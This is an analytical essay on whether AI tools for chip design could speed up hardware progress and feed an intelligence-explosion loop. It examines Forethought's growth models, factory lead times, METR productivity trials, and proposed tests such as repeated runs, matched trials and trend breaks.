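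The answers he got ranged from a gain of under 1 percent to a thousandfold speed-up. An engineer who had worked on chip layout and verification expected less than 1 percent more performance, because the placement of blocks is not the main limit on a chip's performance. This engineer saw more value in faster design work, since layout tools often ran for a week, but predicted that companies would use the saved time for further design changes instead of releasing chips sooner. Another respondent, who had helped with software for designing custom hardware, expected speed-ups of 10 to 1,000 times on new kinds of AI model, and 2 to 50 times on existing ones, if automation let companies build a chip for each kind. Someone else objected that specialised chips gain mainly by giving more of their transistors to useful arithmetic. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, and this person thought the remaining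 gain was less than tenfold.

The low and high estimates could both be right, because the low ones are for a better layout of the same chip and the high ones are for a different chip that nobody would otherwise have designed. Most results published since then concern layouts and small circuits, and they fit the low estimates. The closest evidence for the high estimates is Architect Labs' Redwood and Frostbite, whose advantages over existing chips are still projections.

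### The chip technology loop

Forecasters have since modelled the whole feedback loop. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask whether AI that improves AI could make progress very fast. They separate a software loop, in which AI writes better AI software, from two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking work of chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The resulting chips run more and better AI systems, which do more chip research. In the chip production loop, robots build more factories and more chips.

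Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because chip research is more varied, engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, and testing ideas often requires physical experiments. They still think it about 65 percent likely that the chip technology loop, once automated, could keep progress accelerating on its own, and about 75 percent likely that it could do so together with the software loop. They call the 65 percent estimate very rough, and it leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

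They also estimate that better chip technology could multiply the computing available to AI by about a million before reaching physical limits, which they equate with two jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If price-performance grew 49 percent a year, a millionfold gain would take about 35 years, so the forecast is mainly about how much AI could shorten that time.

A better chip design takes time to speed up AI progress. Davidson and colleagues write that factories can start making a new design within weeks, but that producing as many new chips as already exist would take about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every 12 months. Weeks is optimistic for a finished product, since first samples usually take 8 to 12 weeks and few custom chips work correctly in their first manufactured version. The total stock of chips matters more for AI progress,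 and it improves slowly. If the number of chips in use doubles every year and all new chips use a design that is 10 percent better, the whole stock is 5 percent better after one year and 7.5 percent better after two.

### What a rise in research input is worth

Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much extra progress extra research buys. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, measures this with a number *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research effort so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people do. If *P* is price-performance, *I* is cumulative input and *c* is a constant,

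*P* = *c* × *I*^*r*

Doubling all the hardware research ever done would double price-performance if *r* = 1 and multiply it by 2^5, or 32, if *r* = 5.

If AI does all the research, and the amount it does each year is proportional to price-performance, each doubling of *I* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Growth is therefore steady at *r* = 1 and accelerates only if *r* is above 1. At *r* = 3 each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last, and at *r* = 0.5 each takes 1.4 times as long.

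People still do most hardware research, so a smaller change is closer to the present. Suppose AI tools permanently raise each year's research input by 20 percent, while the underlying input keeps growing at its usual rate *n*. Cumulative input at first grows a fifth faster, and so does price-performance. Once the cumulative total is itself nearly 20 percent higher than it would have been, growth has fallen back to its old rate. After *t* years, price-performance exceeds its old path by a factor of

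(1.2 − 0.2 × e^(−*nt*))^*r*

The factor starts at 1 and approaches 1.2^*r*. If price-performance would otherwise grow 49 percent a year, *n* is ln(1.49) / *r*, which gives these values:

| Return *r* | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.68 | 2.49 |

The eventual gain equals about 27 months of ordinary progress at *r* = 5 and about 5.5 months at *r* = 1. Most of the gain at *r* = 5 takes more than ten years to arrive. The first-year gain is nearly the same in every row, so one year of faster progress would provide almost no evidence about *r*.

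The calculation assumes that all growth in price-performance comes from research, that the extra input is as useful as the existing input, that ideas reach products immediately, and that *r* stays constant. It also assumes a single 20 percent rise in research input. If AI tools kept improving, research input would keep rising relative to its old path, and growth could stay high.

It matters, too, whether extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a standard formula from growth economics, which for a technology level *A* and a number of researchers *L* amounts to

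growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher, *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate work, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The long-run return *r* equals *λ*/*β*. A return of 5 could come from *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, or from *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1. In both cases 20 percent more researchers eventually raise the level 2.5-fold. But growth at first speeds up by 20 percent if *λ* = 1 and by only 1.2^0.5 − 1, or 9.5 percent, if *λ* = 0.5. Because *r* is the same in both cases, we cannot tell them apart by estimating *r* from long-run history.

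### Where the return of five comes from

The estimate of five comes from Davidson's earlier report on computing power and AI progress, which used historical data to find that each doubling of all hardware research inputs had recently produced about five doublings of price-performance. Davidson and colleagues lower this to about 3 for the case where AI supplies only thinking work, which they assume makes up 60 percent of the inputs. They then double it to about 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models, so the research workforce improves as well as grows. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries have already been made. After a further, unspecified reduction to account for experts who think the current technology is near its limits, they conclude that *r* is still "comfortably above 1".

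These adjustments are nearly as large as the gap between 5 and 1, and several are round guesses, which fits the authors' description of the note as rough. The relevant figure for price-performance is the 3, or less, because the later doubling applies to the amount of AI research the chips can support.

This derivation uses no measured gain from AI in chip design. If AlphaChip had never worked, the historical return would be practically the same, because it reflects decades of research by people. The forecast also assumes that AI will automate the research. Readers therefore have little reason to revise the 65 percent, whether or not they believe Google's account of AlphaChip.

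Past returns may still be a poor guide to how AI will speed up its own hardware. The proposed physical limits allow a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings. If each doubling of cumulative research kept producing five of those doublings, the world would reach the limits with only 16 times the present total of research. That seems far too little, so the return would probably have to fall well before then. Some past gains also came from steps that companies can take only once or a few times, such as the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

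A sudden increase in researchers could be less productive than the gradual increases of the past. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a shortage of research input has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If automation made input grow extremely quickly, dividing up the work could become the bigger constraint. This is especially likely in chip research, because even a million AI researchers would have to share a limited number of test wafers.

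### Where published gains could enter

Published results could help estimate two inputs to these models, the share of hardware research that AI does and how much faster AI makes that share. By Amdahl's law, tripling the speed of a quarter of the work raises effective research input by 20 percent, as in the example above. Making a sixth of the work instantaneous has the same effect.

According to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), interviewees for a report on chip design thought that a narrow AI designer working 100 times as fast as people might raise price-performance 1.5 to 4 times over the next year, doubling to quadrupling the pace of hardware progress. If 1.5 is the total growth for the year, it would only match the present trend. If the gains come on top of the trend, price-performance would grow between 2.2-fold and 6-fold in the year, which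 is 2 to 4.5 times the current pace and close to the stated range.

The interviewees also thought that a "perfect" GPU design might raise price-performance 10 to 100 times or more. Even a 100-fold gain would be only two of the six orders of magnitude in the estimated millionfold total. Most of the rest would have to come from new manufacturing processes and equipment, which published work on AI chip design barely touches. Both estimates are opinions about systems that did not exist, and Forethought calls the initial speed-up highly uncertain.

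Measured speed-ups would be better inputs than opinions, provided they are typical, because the exponent *r* magnifies any exaggeration. The table uses two speed-ups announced at the 2026 Design Automation Conference: "up to 50 times" for Synopsys's verification agent and 25 to 40 percent shorter debugging cycles in AMD's trial. It assumes that verification is half of design work and debugging is half of verification, and it generously treats design as the whole of hardware research. The last three columns give the eventual increase in price-performance.

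| Figure entered | Research input | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification 50 times faster | 1.96× | 1.96× | 7.5× | 29× |
| Debugging 40% shorter | 1.11× | 1.11× | 1.37× | 1.69× |
| Debugging 25% shorter | 1.07× | 1.07× | 1.21× | 1.38× |

The best-case figure implies less than twice as much research input as the AMD figures, but 17 to 21 times as much eventual progress at *r* = 5. Design is also only part of hardware research. If design made up 40 percent of that research, the 40 percent cut in debugging time would eventually raise price-performance by 23 percent at *r* = 5, instead of 69 percent.

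Proxy cost can be misleading even about which of two layouts is better. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip beat the human expert on proxy cost, but its finished layout was worse. A forecaster who used the proxy cost would therefore count this worse layout as progress.

A forecaster can also easily enter a real gain in the wrong place. A layout that makes a whole system 3 percent more cost-effective raises *P* by 3 percent, once. It doesn't mean that the company did 3 percent more research. The same 3 percent would grow to 1.03^5 − 1, or 16 percent, if it were entered as research input at *r* = 5. To justify a change in research input, a study has to show that engineers finished more design work of equal quality, but most published results on layouts and circuits measure the quality of one design.

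### The 2026 models and the time round the loop

The companion note from 2025 drew on unfinished mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who have since published a fuller model with Davidson and Anton Korinek in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produced a singularity, a point where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years.

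The 5 percent isn't directly comparable to the large share of chip teams that already use AI, because using a tool is different from automating the work it helps with. The scenario's far larger assumption is that software research is fully automated, and chip design results have no bearing on that. The scenario therefore depends little on AI-designed hardware and is weak support for expecting large gains from it.

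Models like the one above let improvements feed back continuously, but in reality a chip must be designed, made and put to work before it can help design the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if this "generation time" cannot fall towards zero, growth can speed up enormously but cannot reach a singularity, where it becomes infinite at a finite date.

In a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, computers do all the work of doubling their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends on every doubling taking half as long as the one before. With real chips, the time a factory needs would eventually limit how short each step could be. If each chip generation doubled performance and companies shortened the gap between generations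 from 24 months to a minimum of 6, growth would rise from 41 percent a year to 300 percent a year and stay there. That would transform AI hardware, but speed would never become infinite.

The paper estimates generation times ranging from seconds, for an agent that rewrites the software around itself, to decades, for a successor to ASML's current printing technology. A new chip design on an existing process falls in between. The paper also shows that, without strong assumptions about what happens later, measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will become infinite. A historical return above 1 is therefore some evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one.

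The model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) leaves separate research sectors for software, hardware and data to future extensions. The paper also leaves for later the measurement of returns to research when an economy departs from steady growth, as a sudden increase in AI researchers would cause it to do. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops beyond software could take 5 to 20 years to produce their effects, instead of a few months. On that timescale, chips would be a slower and separate source of acceleration.

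### The companies trying to close the loop

Some companies are building businesses around this loop. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip, now want their company, Ricursive Intelligence, to apply AI to the whole chip design process. In a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the hosts describe the aim as taking the industry from "fabless" to "designless". A fabless company, such as Nvidia, sells chips without owning a factory, and a designless one would sell or use its own chips without employing a large design team.

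The founders argue that much faster design would let chips, AI models and applications develop together. Designers now have to guess which models will be popular when a chip arrives a year or more later, so they tend to build general-purpose chips. If design took weeks, a company could fit a chip to a model it already had. The podcast's hosts go further and suggest that making chip design widely available could bring superintelligence sooner.

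This argument is the high answer to Kokotajlo's question, in which the benefit comes from making chips that nobody would otherwise have paid for. It doesn't depend on AlphaChip having beaten human layouts by a few percent. AlphaChip's use in several generations of TPUs shows that the founders can get a tool into real products, but it is weak evidence for the larger plan, because Google's engineers still chose the architecture and AlphaChip only placed the macros. Architect Labs' two-week design of Redwood is better evidence on speed, though only for a small chip.

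Independent reporting describes narrower success. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* quotes a Berkeley researcher who says "there is still a lot of human guidance", and finds that AI does best in parts of the design process where the problem is well structured and a reliable program can score the answer. Adders are such a case, since software can prove them correct and measure their size. Choosing how much memory to give a chip that will run next year's AI models is much harder to score, and such choices have mattered more to past progress.

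### Factories and lead times

The most common objection to these forecasts is that factories, not designers, limit the supply of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, and a new leading-edge factory four to five. ASML's machines alone take 12 to 18 months to deliver. Each tenfold increase in a company's spending on computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Epoch AI calculates that on current trends one company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but lengthening lead times delay this to about 2035.

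An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States makes a similar case in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The engineer expects that an AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in leading-edge factory capacity from 14 percent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. After three years the world would have 8 to 11 percent more capacity than otherwise. AI could analyse defects faster, but a single batch of wafers can take months to pass through a factory, and its defects depend on interactions among thousands of steps that nobody can yet simulate. Faster planning also would not shorten the month or so that concrete needs to reach full strength when a factory is built.

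The engineer says the estimate is ultimately a guess, and the post gives ASML's output of its most advanced machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The post is better evidence about which steps take time than about the exact growth rate.

Both accounts are mainly about making more chips, so neither is an argument against better designs. The Samsung engineer explicitly treats progress in hardware design as a separate path. A shortage of factories makes design more valuable. If the world can produce only a fixed number of wafers, a design that does 10 percent more computing per wafer gives 10 percent more computing from the same factories, without a five-year wait.

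The objection does limit how far design can go alone. Once designers have made the improvements that one manufacturing process allows, they need the next process, and progress then depends on how quickly factories can introduce it. Davidson and colleagues answer that AI would shorten the delays too, and that companies would start with the improvements that need no factory changes. That is plausible for design and planning, but the Samsung engineer's point is that better planning does not shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory or the time concrete takes to harden.

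### The critics tested older systems

Much of the evidence against AI chip design concerns methods several years old, such as the version of AlphaChip that the San Diego researchers tested. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Agents built on such models can write a chip's code, run the design tools, read the error reports and try again. This covers far more of an engineer's job than AlphaChip did, so the San Diego results cannot show that these agents are weak at chip design.

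This is a good reason to expect more from AI in chip design than the older studies suggest, and it weakens any forecast that extends their small gains. But 27 hours is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured on software problems with checkable answers. If a project were a chain of ten such tasks, with no checking or second attempts, it would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Good checkers greatly improve those odds, because an agent can repeat a failed task until it passes. Chip designers have good checkers for whether a circuit gives the right answers, but for power and timing they need post-route results, which take hours or days however fast the agent is. If those runs take 60 percent of the time needed to optimise a block, even an agent whose own work took no time would make the optimisation only 1.67 times as fast.

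Results on METR's tasks are even harder to extend to hardware research. Forethought points out that a model could reach an unlimited time horizon by doing the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, yet still lack abilities the benchmark does not test, such as creativity or learning from few examples. Inventing a number format that works with half as many bits may require those abilities.

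If results from 2021 to 2024 are too old to count against the forecasts, AlphaChip's shorter wires and DSO.ai's hundred tape-outs from the same years are also too old to support them. The direct evidence would then come from the agents of 2026, whose best-documented chips are small and have not yet been manufactured.

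## Tests that would show AI is speeding up hardware

Chip companies could test most claims about AI design tools with the blocks, software and staff they already have. Five kinds of evidence would help, listed roughly from the weakest support for a forecast to the strongest: repeated runs on public designs, matched trials inside a company, measurements of manufactured chips, records of how long projects take, and a break in the industry's price-performance trend. A better layout of a public design is several steps away from faster hardware progress, which a break in the trend would show directly. But it is much easier to work out what AI contributed to one layout than to a whole industry's trend.

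### Repeated runs on public designs

The San Diego studies come closest to a good public test because they use open designs, report post-route results and repeat their runs. Cadence let Cheng and colleagues publish the scripts that drive its software, so anyone with a licence for the same versions can repeat every step. Few other researchers work this way. The San Diego team lists eleven papers on reinforcement learning for macro placement that tested their methods only on old contest circuits and gave no post-route results.

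A test also needs enough runs to tell a gain from luck. In nine AlphaChip runs on Ariane at 7 nanometres, the slowest signal missed its 900-picosecond target by 136 picoseconds on average. The achievable clock period therefore averaged 1,036 picoseconds, with a standard deviation of 29.5, or 2.85 percent. If a new method really shortens the period by 3 percent, the number of runs that each method needs is about

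*n* = 16 × (spread / gain)² = 16 × (2.85 / 3)² ≈ 14.4

which rounds up to 15. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the methods are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain, which statisticians call 80 percent power.

Because the formula squares the ratio, detecting a gain a third as large takes nine times as many runs. The table applies the formula to other measures of the same circuit.

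| Measure | Spread between runs | Runs per method for a 3% gain | Runs per method for a 1% gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 0.27% | 2 | 2 |
| Wire length | 1.45% | 4 | 34 |
| Clock period | 2.85% | 15 | 130 |
| Clock period, with varied cell clusters | 5.8% | About 60 | About 540 |

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when its answer is small, so two runs for power is a bare minimum. The last row comes from 30 annealing layouts that varied both the seed and the grouping of standard cells. One layout missed its target by 398 picoseconds and accounts for most of the spread in that row. Rare failures like this make any simple formula unreliable, and a tester should report them instead of dropping them. For total negative slack, detecting even a halving would take about 20 runs.

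At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues cite, 15 AlphaChip runs on this circuit would cost about $18,000, or about $1,200 each, while 15 annealing runs would cost about $520.

Those runs would settle the question for Ariane only. Repeating a test on one design shows how much luck affects that design, but the size of the gain also changes from one design to another. In the six comparisons in the older technologies, the commercial placer's power saving over AlphaChip ranged from −1.9 to 8.2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. That is 13 times the run-to-run spread in power on Ariane, and no number of extra Ariane runs would reduce it. If each design supplies one comparison between two methods, detecting an average gain of 3 percent takes about

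8 × (3.5 / 3)² ≈ 11 designs

with a few runs on each. The San Diego studies had three designs. Eleven is itself a rough figure, because six comparisons on three designs give only a crude estimate of the spread.

Public designs have another weakness now that language models do the designing, because a model may have seen a design, and good layouts of it, during training. Toner, Beers and colleagues point out this risk for benchmarks of AI research in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from a workshop at Georgetown University. A good public test would therefore include some new designs that the organisers release only when the test begins.

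### Matched trials inside a company

A company can avoid that problem by testing on its own unreleased blocks, which are also more like the chips that matter for AI. The AI tool and the engineers should start from the same netlist and get the same deadline, processor hours and number of full tool runs. If the power of random layouts has a standard deviation of 2 percent, a company that gave the tool 90 runs and its engineers 10 could expect the tool's best layout to use nearly 2 percent less power, even if the tool had learned nothing.

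The company should also choose the blocks before anyone sees a result, report every block including the failures, and count the hours that specialists spend setting up the AI tool. It could copy the blind judging from Google's 2020 ranking of TPU layouts, but should also publish how much better each winning layout was and how much computing went into each layout.

A trial like this can show that a tool beats the alternatives on one company's chip blocks, but not that it would help a company with weaker engineers or less familiar designs. Outsiders also have to trust that the company isn't publishing only its successes.

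### Measurements on manufactured chips

Even post-route results are predictions, so a chip's real speed and power use can be measured only once it is made. Measuring finished chips would show how accurate the projections for Redwood and Frostbite are. Determining AI's contribution would also require making a version designed without AI. For example, OpenAI has measured Jalapeño's efficiency, but no version without AI-made circuits exists for comparison.

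The cleanest arrangement would put both versions of a block side by side on one test chip. Transistors vary between wafers and between chips, and comparing neighbouring blocks on the same chip removes much of that variation. The team could measure many copies of the chip. Sharing a manufacturing run on an older process would keep the cost down, but the result might not hold for the most advanced processes. The test would cover only a few blocks, so it would provide little evidence about whether AI is improving chips faster with each generation.

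### Records of design time

Forecasts of a feedback loop depend heavily on how much more design work a team can finish, which measurements of a chip do not show. Companies already record the engineer-months each project takes and the dates it starts and tapes out. To make these records comparable, the start date needs a fixed definition, such as the day managers approved the specification. Without one, the same project can appear to take nine months or sixteen, as Jalapeño did. The records should also give the share of reused code and the number of failed first chips. The best comparisons would be between successive chips in one product line, but even these chips differ in complexity and staff.

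Counts of output are easier to collect and easier to misread. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, estimated what this meant for each researcher's total output with a standard economic formula,

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *β* at one half, eight times the code gives 2.83 times the output. If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, *M* falls to 4.4, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Design code is a smaller part of a chip project. If a team spent 15 percent of its time writing it, eight times the code would give only 8^0.15 ≈ 1.37 times the output.

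Records of time saved can also overstate the gain, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for code, and the engineer now writes eight pieces of code and the same four documents. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a 33 percent speed-up. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a 50 percent speed-up. Under METR's assumptions, the real gain in value lies between the two. The range widens when AI reduces a task to almost no time. A layout team whose agent tries 200 floorplans instead of five has not done 40 times as much useful work. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI and METR (2026) both treat time savings estimated from the work of coding agents as an upper bound on the gain.

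Surveying engineers is easy, but their answers are a poor substitute for measurement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew the organisation's earlier research on such estimates, reported the smallest gains in value.

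### Random assignment of tasks

That earlier research was a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers, and it is a good model for tests in chip design. Each developer listed the tasks they planned to do, a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one, and they recorded how long it took (METR, 2026). With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

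METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' results suggest that the slowdown in the first trial had disappeared.

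METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers had come to depend on AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably discouraged some people too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Those are the tasks they were most likely to hold back.

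A chip company could avoid some of these problems. Managers could list the tasks before they are randomly assigned, so that engineers would not choose which ones to submit. Many chip tasks also have clear completion criteria, such as reaching a coverage target or getting every signal on a layout to arrive on time, so a rushed job would not count as finished. The company would need to record engineer hours and elapsed days separately, because design tools run overnight or while the engineer works on something else. It should also track bugs that turn up later.

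METR lists other study designs that would suit chip work, including having some people do fixed tasks with AI and others do them without it. A company that plans to give all its teams an AI agent gradually could randomly choose which teams get it first and compare them with the teams still waiting.

METR's intervals show that such trials are too imprecise to measure a saving of 4 percent. But vendors claim that their agents at least double productivity, and a halving of the time per task would be clear in a trial of that size. A trial of separate tasks would not show how much sooner the chip tapes out, since the tasks that AI speeds up may not be the ones holding up the project. The company would need its project records to measure that.

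### A break in the trend

If AI were speeding up hardware progress substantially, price-performance would eventually grow faster than Epoch AI's 49 percent a year. This is the most relevant evidence for a forecast, and it would come late. The 90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent, implies a standard error of about 0.061 in the logarithm of yearly growth. If Epoch AI measured a later period equally precisely, the difference between the two periods would have a standard error of 0.061 × √2 ≈ 0.086. An 80 percent chance of detecting the change would take a difference of 2.8 times that, or 0.24, and

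1.49 × e^0.24 ≈ 1.89

so growth would have to rise from 49 to about 89 percent a year. An extra 10 percent gain with every chip generation, which would raise growth to 56 percent, would probably go unnoticed.

A visible break in the trend could also come from a new chip generation, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, or a fall in Nvidia's profit margin. AI would be a more convincing explanation if companies that adopted AI design tools early improved their chips faster than those that waited, and if their project records showed more design work per engineer.

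METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a break in a trend, even with inside access. It asked whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

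The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though outsiders would have struggled to rule out that explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. New chips come out less often than new AI models, so a similar study of chip design would have fewer data points.

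### Neutral testing and company secrets

The assessment is also a precedent for testing claims that depend on secret data. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

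The terms also left room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

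A neutral laboratory could test AI chip design tools on several unreleased blocks supplied by a company. It would run the AI tool, a random search and the company's usual method with equal budgets, then publish ratios, such as one layout's power divided by another's, as the San Diego team did for its commercial 12-nanometre process. If the company also disclosed each block's share of the chip's power and area, readers could estimate the gain for the whole chip without seeing the circuits.

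Licences would be harder to deal with. Cadence has allowed scripts to be published, so vendors will sometimes cooperate, but Cheng and colleagues say they did not benchmark the design tools themselves. Comparing DSO.ai with random search would need broader permission from Synopsys. Large chip companies may have more influence than researchers, since they could ask for the right to publish such a comparison when they renew their licences.

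Industry's main objection is confidentiality, and reporting ratios does not fully answer it. Rivals could learn something just from knowing that a tool works well on one type of block. If a company removes too much detail, as in Anthropic's case, readers have to rely on the tester's judgement. Toner and colleagues describe a compromise in which companies give detailed data to the government and a general account to the public. Their workshop report lists chip design among the AI research tasks to track with benchmarks. It also warns that strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to release.

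The other objection is the extra work, since half the tasks in a randomised trial have to be done without the tool. Suppose 40 tasks would each take 20 hours without AI and 10 with it. Doing 20 of them without AI takes 200 extra hours, or about five weeks of one engineer's time, which is very little for a project with a hundred engineers. If the tool saves no time, the only extra work is record-keeping. METR expects trials to get more expensive as AI improves, because the work without AI takes relatively longer. But larger gains also need fewer tasks to detect, which partly offsets this. Engineers' reluctance to work without AI may be the bigger obstacle.

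Some people in the industry already support part of this programme. Chen and colleagues, who include AlphaChip co-lead Azalia Mirhoseini and employees of Google, Nvidia, Synopsys and AMD, call open datasets and standard benchmarks critical for reproducible research on chip design software. The organisers of the 2026 placement contest plan to judge the leading entries on finished layouts, which is a small step in that direction. A company could go further by releasing an old block that it no longer sells, along with the layouts its engineers and AI tools produced for it.
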